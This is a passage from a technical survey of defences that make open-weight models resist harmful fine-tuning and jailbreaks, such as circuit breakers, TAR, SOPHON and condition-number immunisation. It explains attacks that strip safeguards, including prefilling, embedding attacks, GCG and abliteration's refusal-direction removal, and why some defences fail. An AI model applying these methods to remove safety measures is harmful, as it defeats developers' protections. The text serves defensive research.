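RMU is also imprecise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for disturbing activations regardless of the features they encode, even though hazardous and ordinary knowledge can share features.

### Turning activations away from their old direction

Representation rerouting has a different purpose, which is to stop a chat model from completing a harmful answer whatever prompt elicited it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, first tried steering towards a constant random vector, as RMU does, but training did not converge. They then dropped the fixed target and minimised

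$$c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big) + c_r\,\|b - b'\|.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the old and new activations of a harmful answer, and $b$ and $b'$ are those of harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Once it reaches 0, the first term has no further effect. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

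For models that already refuse well, the harmful data contain answers without the requests. If the requests were included, the model might represent the text as something to refuse, and training would miss the activations that matter once an attacker gets past the refusal.

The loss can reach zero without erasing anything. Suppose two harmful answers have the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, and training turns them into $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. The cosine between each answer's old and new activations is now zero, but the two answers are as far apart as before. The output breaks down because the later layers have learned to use the old direction, and fine-tuning could train them to use the new one.

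On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rerouting lowered the average rate of harmful compliance over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%, and left the score on a conversation test almost unchanged. One condition was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Its success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Another was the embedding attack, which optimises the vectors that represent the input words instead of choosing words. This attack needs access to the weights but does not change them, and its success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6%.

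The last figure did not hold up when Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and reached a 100% success rate in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

### Grouping harmful activations

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that rerouting neither groups harmful activations nor separates them explicitly from harmless ones. Their method does both with a triplet loss, which compares two distances and requires one to exceed the other by a margin. Let $\mu$ be the average of the new harmful activations in a batch. The losses for one harmful and one harmless example are

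$$\ell_{\mathrm{harm}} = \max\!\big(0,\ d(h',\mu) - d(h',h) + m_h\big),$$

$$\ell_{\mathrm{safe}} = \max\!\big(0,\ d(b,b') - d(b',\mu) + m_b\big).$$

The first term pulls a harmful activation towards the harmful group's average and away from its old position. The second keeps a harmless activation near its old position and away from the harmful group. A third keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

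Suppose each activation is a single number and $d$ is the ordinary distance. Two harmful texts start at 2 and 4, a harmless one stays at 0, and the margins are $m_h = 6$ and $m_b = 5$. Before training, $\mu = 3$, so each harmful loss is $1 - 0 + 6 = 7$ and the harmless loss is $0 - 3 + 5 = 2$. The table shows what happens as the harmful texts move.

| New harmful activations | Average $\mu$ | Average harmful loss | Harmless loss | Threshold between the two harmful texts |
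|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 and 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 and 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | none |

The last two rows have the same loss, although only the last one erases the difference between the harmful texts. Moving both texts by seven units satisfies the margins without grouping them. Real training uses margins of 500 and 1,500 on activations with thousands of dimensions, and the pull towards the average acts until the harmful margin is satisfied. Some grouping is therefore likely, but the loss does not require the difference between harmful texts to disappear.

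Simko and colleagues also tried a harder version of the training, in which they inserted a small module between two layers, trained it to make the model give harmful answers, and used the resulting activations as additional harmful examples. The table compares attack success rates (in %) on Llama 3 8B. GCG automatically searches for text that makes the model comply when added to a request. For the embedding attack, the table reports the best of six attempts on each of 41 requests.

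| Model | GCG, StrongREJECT judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.8 | 90.2 | 100 |
| Rerouting | 1.4 | 29.3 | 90.2 |
| Contrastive | 0 | 12.2 | 65.9 |
| Contrastive, harder training | 0 | 4.9 | 75.6 |

The judges' scores differ widely partly because the HarmBench judge tends to classify an answer by its first words, even when the rest is nonsense. A rerouted model often starts to comply and then becomes incoherent, which is close to what the method's designers intended. The contrastive method was weaker on another model, Mistral 7B, where the embedding attack still succeeded on 34.1% of requests according to the StrongREJECT judge, compared with 41.5% for rerouting.

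### Fine-tuning the redirected models

None of these tests changed the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, including the published rerouting and contrastive models. For each attack, they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by at most a tenth. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simko worked on both the contrastive method and *TamperBench*, so this evaluation did not come from a rival group.

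The threshold of 0.74 does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the worst attack on a given model may have been the embedding attack, which was already known to work against both methods. There is still good reason to expect fine-tuning to work against them too. Both defences train LoRA adapters, and an attacker can train one of similar size on harmful answers. The attacker's loss depends on how likely the model is to produce those answers, whatever the direction or position of its activations. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the activations back or by adapting the layers that take them as input.

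### Separable prompts without refusals

Contrastive learning and non-transferable learning both push restricted representations away from permitted ones. This might protect a language model, partly because a model must recognise harmful requests to refuse them selectively. The contrastive experiments partly test this idea by removing the term that pushes harmless activations away from the harmful group. The embedding attack succeeded on 3 of 41 requests without the term and 5 with it, while GCG's success rate was 1.4% without it and zero with it. These differences are too small to show that explicit separation helps, although moving harmful activations from their old positions may separate them from harmless ones even without the term.

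Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine the question more directly in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models on up to 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% to 96% of the harmful test requests. After 100 examples, it refused almost none. They then checked whether harmful prompts could still be distinguished from harmless ones using the model's activations.

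They trained a linear probe on the original model's activations at the last token of each prompt, then applied it unchanged to the attacked model. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). Across 24 combinations of layer, attack size and random seed on Llama, AUROC ranged from 0.892 to 0.997, so harmful and harmless prompts remained linearly separable.

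These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance because its training data included the same 400 prompts. On new prompts, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts, with no language model, reached 0.813, so vocabulary alone is enough to make much of the distinction.

Safety training also contributes little to this separability. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models without safety training and tested them on held-out prompts. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions of the same models. Pretraining on ordinary text evidently provides most of the separation, which is present even in models that have not learned to refuse.

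Another experiment rules out subtle damage to the early representations as the cause of the loss of refusal. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the attack on the rest. The frozen layers produce the same activations for any prompt as in the original model, so a probe on them would perform exactly as well as before. Refusal still fell to between 0% and 1%, because the upper layers had learned to respond differently to the same information. A separate safety classifier rated 89% to 92% of the answers unsafe.

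Freezing did help against a very small attack. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, the partly frozen model still refused 91% to 96% of requests, while the unfrozen one refused at most 5%. Freezing may therefore make refusal slightly harder to remove, but it did not preserve refusal against 100 examples.

### When clearer separation accompanied stronger resistance

Kuo and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They compared an undefended Llama model with two defended ones. TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, while SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Their main attack, abliteration, needs no fine-tuning. It subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, scales the result to a unit vector $r$, and removes that direction from a layer's output weights:

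$$W' = W(I - \alpha\, r r^{\top}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the whole component along $r$. The attack succeeded on 85% of BeaverTails questions against the undefended 8-billion-parameter model, 73% against SEAM and 26% against TAR. Fine-tuning on data that were one-tenth harmful produced the same ranking, with success rates of 76.6%, 73.4% and 50.4%. In two-dimensional plots of the activations after abliteration, TAR separated harmful from harmless inputs most clearly, followed by SEAM and then the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a strong safeguard must be able to distinguish the two.

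Lee and colleagues probed activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, whereas the plots show activations after the model has generated 128 tokens, when they also reflect the answer. A refusal and a set of cooking instructions are very different texts, so a model that refuses harmful requests more often would tend to show clearer separation even if it recognised harm no better. The separation in the plots could therefore be a result of the resistance.

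Kuo and colleagues' other plots support this reading. In a smaller undefended model, harmful and harmless prompts were clearly distinguishable after abliteration, before the model began its answer, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. During the answer, the activations for harmful prompts on which the attack succeeded moved towards those for harmless prompts. The activations for some harmful prompts that the model still refused moved the same way, so even separation during the answer did not fully determine whether the model refused.

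The comparison is also weak evidence for a general rule. Kuo and colleagues judged the separation by eye and did not plot it after fine-tuning. Two unrelated rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six. TAR had also lost much of its general ability, which may have made it worse at giving harmful answers too. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. The size of TAR's advantage on HarmBench is also uncertain, because one table gives abliteration a 33% success rate against it and another gives 77% for what should be the same search.

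The findings are compatible if recognising harm is separate from responding to it. Suppose a model computes a harmfulness score $s$ from its activations and refuses when $s > b$. Harmless prompts score 0 and harmful ones score 1. With $b = 0.5$, the model refuses every harmful prompt. Fine-tuning that raises $b$ to 2 removes every refusal but leaves the scores and their separation unchanged. If all prompts had the same score, no choice of $b$ would let the model refuse only the harmful ones. Selective refusal therefore requires some separation, but separation does not determine how later layers use it. RepNoise fits this pattern, since the version that resisted fine-tuning best left probe accuracy almost unchanged.

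### Using separability for detection

A developer who runs the model can use the separation directly by monitoring activations with a probe and stopping the answer when the probe detects harm. Zou and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the answer with a refusal whenever the probe flagged any word. Average attack success over five settings fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and to 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probes, so these figures do not cover attacks designed to evade the probes.

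Fine-tuning makes detection harder even when the ranking of prompts stays the same. Suppose harmless prompts score −2 and −1, harmful ones score 1 and 2, and the probe's threshold is 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts still rank highest, so AUROC is still 1. But all four scores are below the threshold, so the probe labels every prompt harmless and its accuracy falls to 50%. Lee and colleagues found such shifts in practice. After attacks with 100 examples on the six models, accuracy at the original threshold was at most 60% in 49 of 72 cases.

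The developer can adjust the threshold using harmless prompts alone. On new prompts for Llama, this raised average accuracy from 60.2% to 71.3%, where chance is 50%. The probe may be useful as one signal among several on a hosted fine-tuning service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

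## Making the restricted task slow to relearn

Most of the methods described so far change a network's representations or outputs in the hope that this will also make it resist fine-tuning. RMU's loss, for example, has no term for the effect of further training. Other methods are explicitly designed to slow relearning. Some simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until those attacks fail. Others use optimisation theory to shape the loss that an attacker must reduce.

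### Training against a simulated attacker

The rehearsal reverses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks in a few steps. The defender looks for weights from which a network learns the restricted task badly. Write $A(\theta)$ for the weights that an attack $A$ produces from the released weights $\theta$. The defender then minimises

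$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\mathrm{res}}(A(\theta))\big] + \mu\, L_{\mathrm{perm}}(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ sets how much the permitted task counts. An inner loop computes $A(\theta)$ by fine-tuning a copy of the network on restricted data. An outer loop measures how well the copy does and changes the original weights so that the next copy does worse.

The outer loop needs to know how a change to $\theta$ affects the loss after the attack. For an attack of one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the chain rule gives

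$$\nabla_\theta\, L(A(\theta)) = (I - \eta H)\,\nabla L(A(\theta)),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the attacker's loss. Each further step adds another such factor. Computing them all is expensive, so the methods below drop them. They take the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones.

We can calculate the error from this shortcut for a single weight $w$. Suppose the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12 h w^2$ with $\eta h = 0.1$, so that every step shrinks $w$ by 10%. After 50 steps, $w$ is about 0.5% of its starting value, so moving the start by one unit moves the end by about 0.005. Using the shortcut, we would calculate that the end moves by a full unit, which is about 190 times too large. In a network with many weights, the error is largest in the directions where the attack undoes the defender's changes fastest.

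### SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied this approach in *SOPHON* to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. They consider the defence successful if fine-tuning the protected network takes at least as much effort as training a new one from random weights.

Training runs for 800 rounds, each with one update against simulated attacks and one to preserve the permitted task. In every round, each of three A100 graphics cards runs a 50-step attack with a random learning rate and batch size. The attacks retrain the whole network with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and some first replace the last layer with a random one. The defender's loss sums the attacked copy's error after every step, so that a defence cannot succeed by slowing only the start of the attack. In total, the defender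 computes 120,000 attack steps, compared with 5,000 in the main test's attack.

When Deng and colleagues maximised the ordinary classification loss, training was unstable, as with other methods that maximise an error, and sometimes produced invalid numbers. They replace that loss with one of two losses that have a minimum. The inverse cross-entropy, $-\log(1 - p_y)$, has a gradient of size $p_y$ with respect to the correct class's score, so the gradient shrinks as the network stops giving the right answer. The other loss pulls the output towards equal probabilities for all $C$ classes, and its gradient with respect to the score of class $j$ has size $|p_j - 1/C|$. It needs no labels, so it discourages every classification task on the restricted images. The inverse cross-entropy targets one task, such as predicting race from a face, and can leave other predictions from the same face intact.

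The main test used CAFormer, a network with 54 million weights, with ImageNette as the permitted domain and CIFAR10 as the restricted domain. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 (in %) after 20 passes over the attacker's data. Training from random weights reached 62.7%.

| Network | Retrain everything | New last layer, rest frozen | New last layer, retrain everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
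| NTL | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

SOPHON kept accuracy on the restricted task close to chance and lowered accuracy on the permitted task from 99.6% to 96.2%. Results were similar with four other restricted datasets and four other architectures, and restricted accuracy never exceeded 19.6%.

The middle column also shows that a new last layer did better on NTL's frozen features (56.2%) than on the undefended network's (44.5%). NTL had trained the network to misclassify labelled restricted images, and this apparently made their classes easier to tell apart. In this case, separating the domains increased the class information available to a simple head.

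The attacks in the table used an optimiser with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. With three adaptive optimisers, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so Deng and colleagues continued to 50. Adadelta reached 78.8% and Adam 75.6%, 10 to 13 points above training from scratch. Adagrad averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs, so some runs probably recovered the task while others stayed near chance. An attacker could keep the best run, as with RepNoise.

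Deng and colleagues stress that these attacks took 40 to 50 passes, while training from scratch needs only three or four to approach its final accuracy. The defence therefore delayed the attacker about tenfold but did not remove the benefit of the pretrained weights. It also failed against the optimiser it was trained to resist when the attack ran for 12,500 steps instead of 50. A shorter attack on a different pair of datasets had also succeeded in the benchmark by Hong and colleagues.

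For diffusion models, the defender trains the network to predict that restricted images contain no noise, which leaves it nothing to remove. With noise of unit variance, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 1. A model pretrained on small photographs and protected against generating faces had an error of 0.990 on faces. The error on permitted images rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. Fine-tuning lowered the error on faces to 0.892 after five passes, 0.750 after 15 and 0.705 after 20. A new model reached 0.490 after ten passes, but the protected model's error was still falling when the test ended.

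### TAR for language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method for language models, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, which does not itself need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, the outer loop makes 750 updates, each against simulated attacks of 64 steps. Even one full attack per update would add up to 48,000 attack steps on an 8-billion-parameter model.

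To preserve useful behaviour, TAR trains on ordinary text with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}} = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2.$$

The term $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual next-word loss. The other term, as in RMU, keeps the activations $h_\theta(x)$ of ordinary text close to their earlier values, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$. The method therefore constrains the representations of harmless text directly and changes those of hazardous text only through the simulated attacks.

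The choice of outer loss mattered a great deal. An earlier method by Henderson and others maximised the attacker's own loss, the cross-entropy. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low for the rest, so the defence had learned to stop only the beginning of the attack. They instead maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when every word is equally likely. With this loss, the defence eventually held for all 64 steps. For refusals, they used a preference loss that rewards the attacked model for favouring a refusal over a compliant answer.

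They tested the knowledge safeguard on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the WMDP questions, where random guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, most of 500 steps. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the restricted one. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, highest after any attack | Other knowledge, undefended → TAR |
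|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 68 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 38 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 36 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

On average, TAR resisted attacks much better than RMU. But an attacker needs only one attack to work, and the biology average hides large differences between attacks. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, while six raised it above 50% and one to 68%, almost the undefended level. Tamirisa and colleagues report that robustness varied for attacks such as LoRA, which train only a small set of added parameters, and for some learning rates outside the range TAR had trained against. The defence also lowered the model's performance on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, a serious failure of the stability condition.

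The refusal version was weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests in a standard test succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Even before any attack, the defence lowered the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

Claims about TAR became more modest between versions of the paper. The preprint, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, described resistance to thousands of steps and included attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the published version claims resistance to hundreds. The preprint also stated that TAR did not resist the attacks that train few parameters.

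One experiment in the preprint does show protection lasting longer than the simulated attacks used in training. In an attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after 200 steps. (Uniform guessing among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give about 11.8.) With an older unlearning method, the loss fell to the level associated with recovery in fewer than 20 steps. Lengthening the simulated attacks made the plateau longer and higher, but the defence then required more computation.

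### Patronus for image generators

A text-to-image model usually has a text encoder that processes the prompt, a diffusion module that turns noise into a compressed image, and a decoder that turns the compressed image into pixels. An ordinary safety filter, which checks the prompt or the finished picture, is easy to delete. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on SOPHON, move the filter into the decoder's weights.

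They train the decoder to output a blank image when given the compressed form of an unsafe image, and to reconstruct safe images normally. They train it on features from both the encoder that compresses training images and the diffusion module, because the two can produce somewhat different features. The method assumes that safe and unsafe images form clearly distinguishable distributions, which will hold less well for borderline images.

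Fine-tuning could undo this training, so Patronus then runs simulated attacks on the decoder and the diffusion module in turn. Each attack fine-tunes a copy on unsafe images for several steps, and the outer update lowers the copy's ability to produce them. A multi-objective balancing algorithm reweights the safety loss and the ordinary image loss at each update, so the defender does not have to fix the weights in advance.

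Li and colleagues measure success with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. After 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, the score on unsafe prompts was still as low as 16.5, which they interpret to mean that the pictures had no recognisable content. Two earlier defences failed much sooner, ESD after about two steps and SafeGen after about ten. The longer delay has been shown only within the stated fine-tuning budget. Li and colleagues call the filter inseparable because it is built into the decoder's weights, but the decoder is still a separate module of the model. Protection against attackers who do not use the supplied decoder would have to come from the diffusion module.

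### Why an unrehearsed attack can succeed

The outer loop optimises an average over the attacks it samples, so the defender has no guarantee against other attacks. Suppose the released weights are at 0 on a line and the restricted task's solution is at 10. The loss is almost flat from 0 to 3 and falls steadily after that. A simulated attack that moves 0.05 per step reaches 2.5 in 50 steps and fails, so the outer loop barely changes the weights. An attack with twice as many steps, or steps twice as long, reaches 5, where the loss is already falling.

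The optimiser affects whether an attack can cross the flat part. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so a gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05 move the weight by 0.00005. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a small but steady gradient still moves the weight by about 0.05. This may be why adaptive optimisers recovered SOPHON's restricted task while momentum did not.

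A defender can train against a wider range of simulated attacks, but attackers can vary the data, optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and choice of trainable weights independently. Five options for each would give 3,125 combinations. Tamirisa and colleagues show that they can patch particular weaknesses after finding them, but this helps only if the defender finds the weaknesses before release.

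### Curvature and the speed of gradient descent

Optimisation theory offers a way to slow attacks without listing them. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* considers an attacker who freezes the feature extractor and trains a linear head by gradient descent. The extractor is linear too. It multiplies the restricted inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, by a matrix $\theta$, so the features are $X\theta$. With head weights $w$ and correct outputs $y$, the squared-error loss and its gradient are

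$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac12\|X\theta w - y\|^2, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(w) = \theta^\top X^\top (X\theta w - y).$$

Differentiating once more gives the Hessian

$$H = \theta^\top K\theta, \qquad K = X^\top X.$$

For centred data, $K$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs multiplied by the number of examples, and $H$ is the same quantity for the features. The labels do not appear in $H$, so the defender can shape the Hessian through $\theta$ without knowing which labels the attacker will use.

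If $w^*$ is the best head, the gradient equals $H(w - w^*)$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the error to

$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (I - \eta H)(w_t - w^*).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $L$ is the largest eigenvalue, a learning rate above $2/L$ makes the error in the steepest direction grow. At $\eta = 1/L$, that error disappears in one step, while the error in the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of only $1 - 1/\kappa$. Here $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the condition number. Halving the slowest error takes

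$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1 - 1/\kappa)}$$

steps, or about 7 for $\kappa = 10$ and about 6,900 for $\kappa = 10{,}000$.

Immunisation requires the same extractor to produce a large $\kappa$ on restricted data and a small $\kappa$ on permitted data. In the example below, permitted inputs vary much more in the first direction than in the second, while restricted inputs vary almost equally in both. The extractor scales the second direction by 10, which multiplies its eigenvalue by 100.

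| | Permitted eigenvalues | Permitted $\kappa$ | Restricted eigenvalues | Restricted $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 100 and 1 | 100 | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| After the extractor | 100 and 100 | 1 | 2 and 100 | 50 |

The permitted head now trains faster than on the raw inputs, while the restricted head's slowest-shrinking error takes 35 steps to halve instead of one. All the information is still there, because dividing the second feature by 10 restores the original inputs.

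The example also contradicts the paper's claim that no extractor can achieve both aims when the main directions of the two datasets coincide and have the same order. Both datasets here vary most in the first direction, yet the extractor achieves both aims. Achieving both is impossible when $K$ for the restricted data is a multiple of $K$ for the permitted data, because every extractor then gives the two tasks the same condition number. The paper's argument relies on a formula for the singular values of $H$ that is generally correct only if the left singular vectors of $\theta$ are also eigenvectors of $K$.

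To find such an extractor, the method adds two regularisers to the permitted task's loss. For a matrix $S$ with $k$ non-zero singular values $\sigma_i$, they are

$$R_{\mathrm{well}}(S) = \tfrac12\Big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \tfrac1p\sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big), \qquad R_{\mathrm{ill}}(S) = \frac{2}{\tfrac1k\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2},$$

where $p$ is the smaller dimension of $S$. Training minimises $R_{\mathrm{well}}$ for the permitted Hessian, which pulls the largest singular value towards the average. It minimises $R_{\mathrm{ill}}$ for the restricted Hessian, which pushes the smallest one away from the average. The paper proves that a small enough step on either regulariser alone moves the condition number the right way, provided the relevant extreme singular value is unique. In training, both regularisers and the classification loss change the same extractor, so the separate guarantees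 do not cover their sum.

The algorithm was also effective in experiments with linear models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, although the theory covers only the linear case. The threat model is much narrower than those most released networks face. An attacker who also trains the extractor changes $\theta$, and with it the Hessian. Even an attacker who trains only a linear head with squared error does not need gradient descent, because linear algebra gives the best head directly.

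### Why flat regions matter too

A large condition number also leaves much of the loss easy to reduce. For example, if two directions have eigenvalues 10,000 and 1, and the error is one unit in each, the starting loss is $\tfrac12(10{,}000 + 1) = 5{,}000.5$. One step at learning rate $1/L$ removes the error in the steep direction and cuts the loss to about 0.5, a 99.99% reduction, although the remaining error will take about 6,900 steps to halve. If the harmful behaviour the attacker wants depends mostly on the steep direction, the defence barely slows the attacker.

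Nguyen and colleagues make this point about the theory behind the earlier method. The usual result is an upper limit on the remaining error, and a limit that falls slowly does not prevent the error itself from falling quickly. They derive a lower limit on the attacker's remaining loss. For a small learning rate $\eta$, it has roughly the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac1\kappa\Big)^{t}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i} \Big(1 - \frac1\kappa\Big)^{t-1-i}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2,$$

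where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. A large $\kappa$ keeps the first part high, but large gradients along the way can make the subtracted sum bigger than it. The loss is certain to stay high only if the condition number is large and the harmful gradients are small, which means that the released weights should lie on a plateau.

A model can have small gradients and still be bad at the harmful task. Under the same assumptions, this requires the loss to be nearly flat in at least one direction, because $\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature. For example, a model whose loss is 5 above the minimum can have a gradient of length 0.1 only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 0.001.

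BECON encourages a plateau in the harmful loss by simulating a single step of length $\rho$ down its gradient. This step lowers the loss by about $\rho\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|$, and training penalises the drop, giving more weight to the examples whose losses change most. Simulating one step takes much less compute than the 50 or 64 steps of SOPHON and TAR, but it captures only how the loss behaves near the released weights.

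The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so BECON approximates it. It splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and calculates each group's average gradient $g_k$. Under this approximation, the largest $\|g_k\|^2$ is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the largest curvature, and the smallest is an upper bound on the smallest non-zero curvature. Training raises the largest $\|g_k\|^2$ and lowers the smallest.

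These aims conflict to some extent, because one part of the loss shrinks the overall harmful gradient while another enlarges the gradient of one group. Both can succeed if the groups' gradients cancel. For example, gradients of 10, −10 and 0 average to zero. But an attacker whose data resembled only the first group would start with a large gradient. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks have more complicated losses, and attackers commonly use adaptive optimisers that enlarge small gradients.

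### Blocking gradients with a protected layer

A more drastic way to make harmful gradients small is to stop them inside the network. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert a fixed layer after the last transformer layer of a language model. For an activation $h$, written as a row vector, its output is

$$O(h) = (h W h^\top)\,h, \qquad W = VV^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in which the defender's harmful activations have no component, so $hV = 0$ for those activations. The layer multiplies each activation by a single number, $hWh^\top = \|hV\|^2$. Every term of the layer's gradient contains $hW$, which is zero for the harmful activations, so no gradient from harmful examples reaches the layers below.

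However, the new layer also distorts the model's outputs, so a second component, the inverse adapter, has to restore the original activations. Suppose activations have two dimensions and $V$ is the second direction. The layer turns $(3, 2)$ into $4 \times (3, 2) = (12, 8)$, and the adapter divides by 4. But the layer turns both $(3, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$, and no adapter can restore both from the same output. Exact blocking would therefore also destroy information the model needs for its answer.

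For activations that are only close to the protected region, the adapter can restore the original activation. But if the adapter exactly inverts the layer, the chain rule implies that together they also leave the gradient unchanged, because the adapter magnifies it by as much as the layer shrinks it. The implementation therefore blocks the gradient with a gate, which measures an activation's distance from the protected region and stops its gradient when that distance is below a chosen threshold.

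An exact protected region would also be hard to find. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, there is no direction in which 4,096 linearly independent activations are all zero. Each token has its own activation, so 41 harmful texts of 100 tokens each could be enough to rule out every direction. The threshold avoids this problem but can block harmless examples. Huang and colleagues report a clear trade-off of this kind on BeaverTails.

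The protection depends on the attacker leaving the gate in place. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider can protect a small part of the model, for example by encryption, while users train the rest. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, arguing that this requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They also limit the attacker to about 100 harmful examples and one graphics card. Under these conditions, in six combinations of model and dataset, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed close to its level before fine-tuning.

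Those results do not apply to an ordinary open-weight release, where the attacker can remove the gate. Any benefit would then depend on encryption or other protection around the gate, which the experiments did not test. The method suits a hosted fine-tuning service better.

### A limit on slowing the attacker

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study the limits of such defences. They treat training-time safety as a problem of controlling the convergence rate. The defender changes the model once, before release, to maximise the number of steps needed to learn a harmful task. The attacker has full access to the weights but lacks the resources to train a model from scratch or distil a new one.

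The analysis assumes that the attacker chooses the learning rate well and that the loss is smooth, meaning that some constant $L$ limits how quickly its gradient can change. Even for the best method that uses only gradients, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given loss grows with $\sqrt{L}$ and with the distance to the solution. Making $L$ 10,000 times larger therefore multiplies that number by about 100.

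A defender could also trap the attacker's fine-tuning in a bad local minimum, which is how Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON's effect. Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising because such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape by adding noise. Increasing the distance to the harmful solution is also difficult, since pretrained weights are usually close to the solutions of many tasks, so the remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

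The paper that introduced the SpecDef defence proves that the largest curvature of the loss has a lower limit that grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix in the network, as long as the neighbouring factors in the calculation are suitably aligned. SpecDef increases selected singular values and adds layers that compensate, so the model's outputs stay the same. For example, in a two-weight network with output $f(x) = b\,a\,x$, the weights $a = b = 1$ and the weights $a = 100$, $b = 0.01$ give the same outputs. But for a squared-error loss $\tfrac12(ba - 1)^2$, the largest curvature is 2 in the first case and about 10,000 in the second, so the highest stable learning rate drops from 1 to 0.0002. With enough scaling, stable updates become too small to have any numerical effect.

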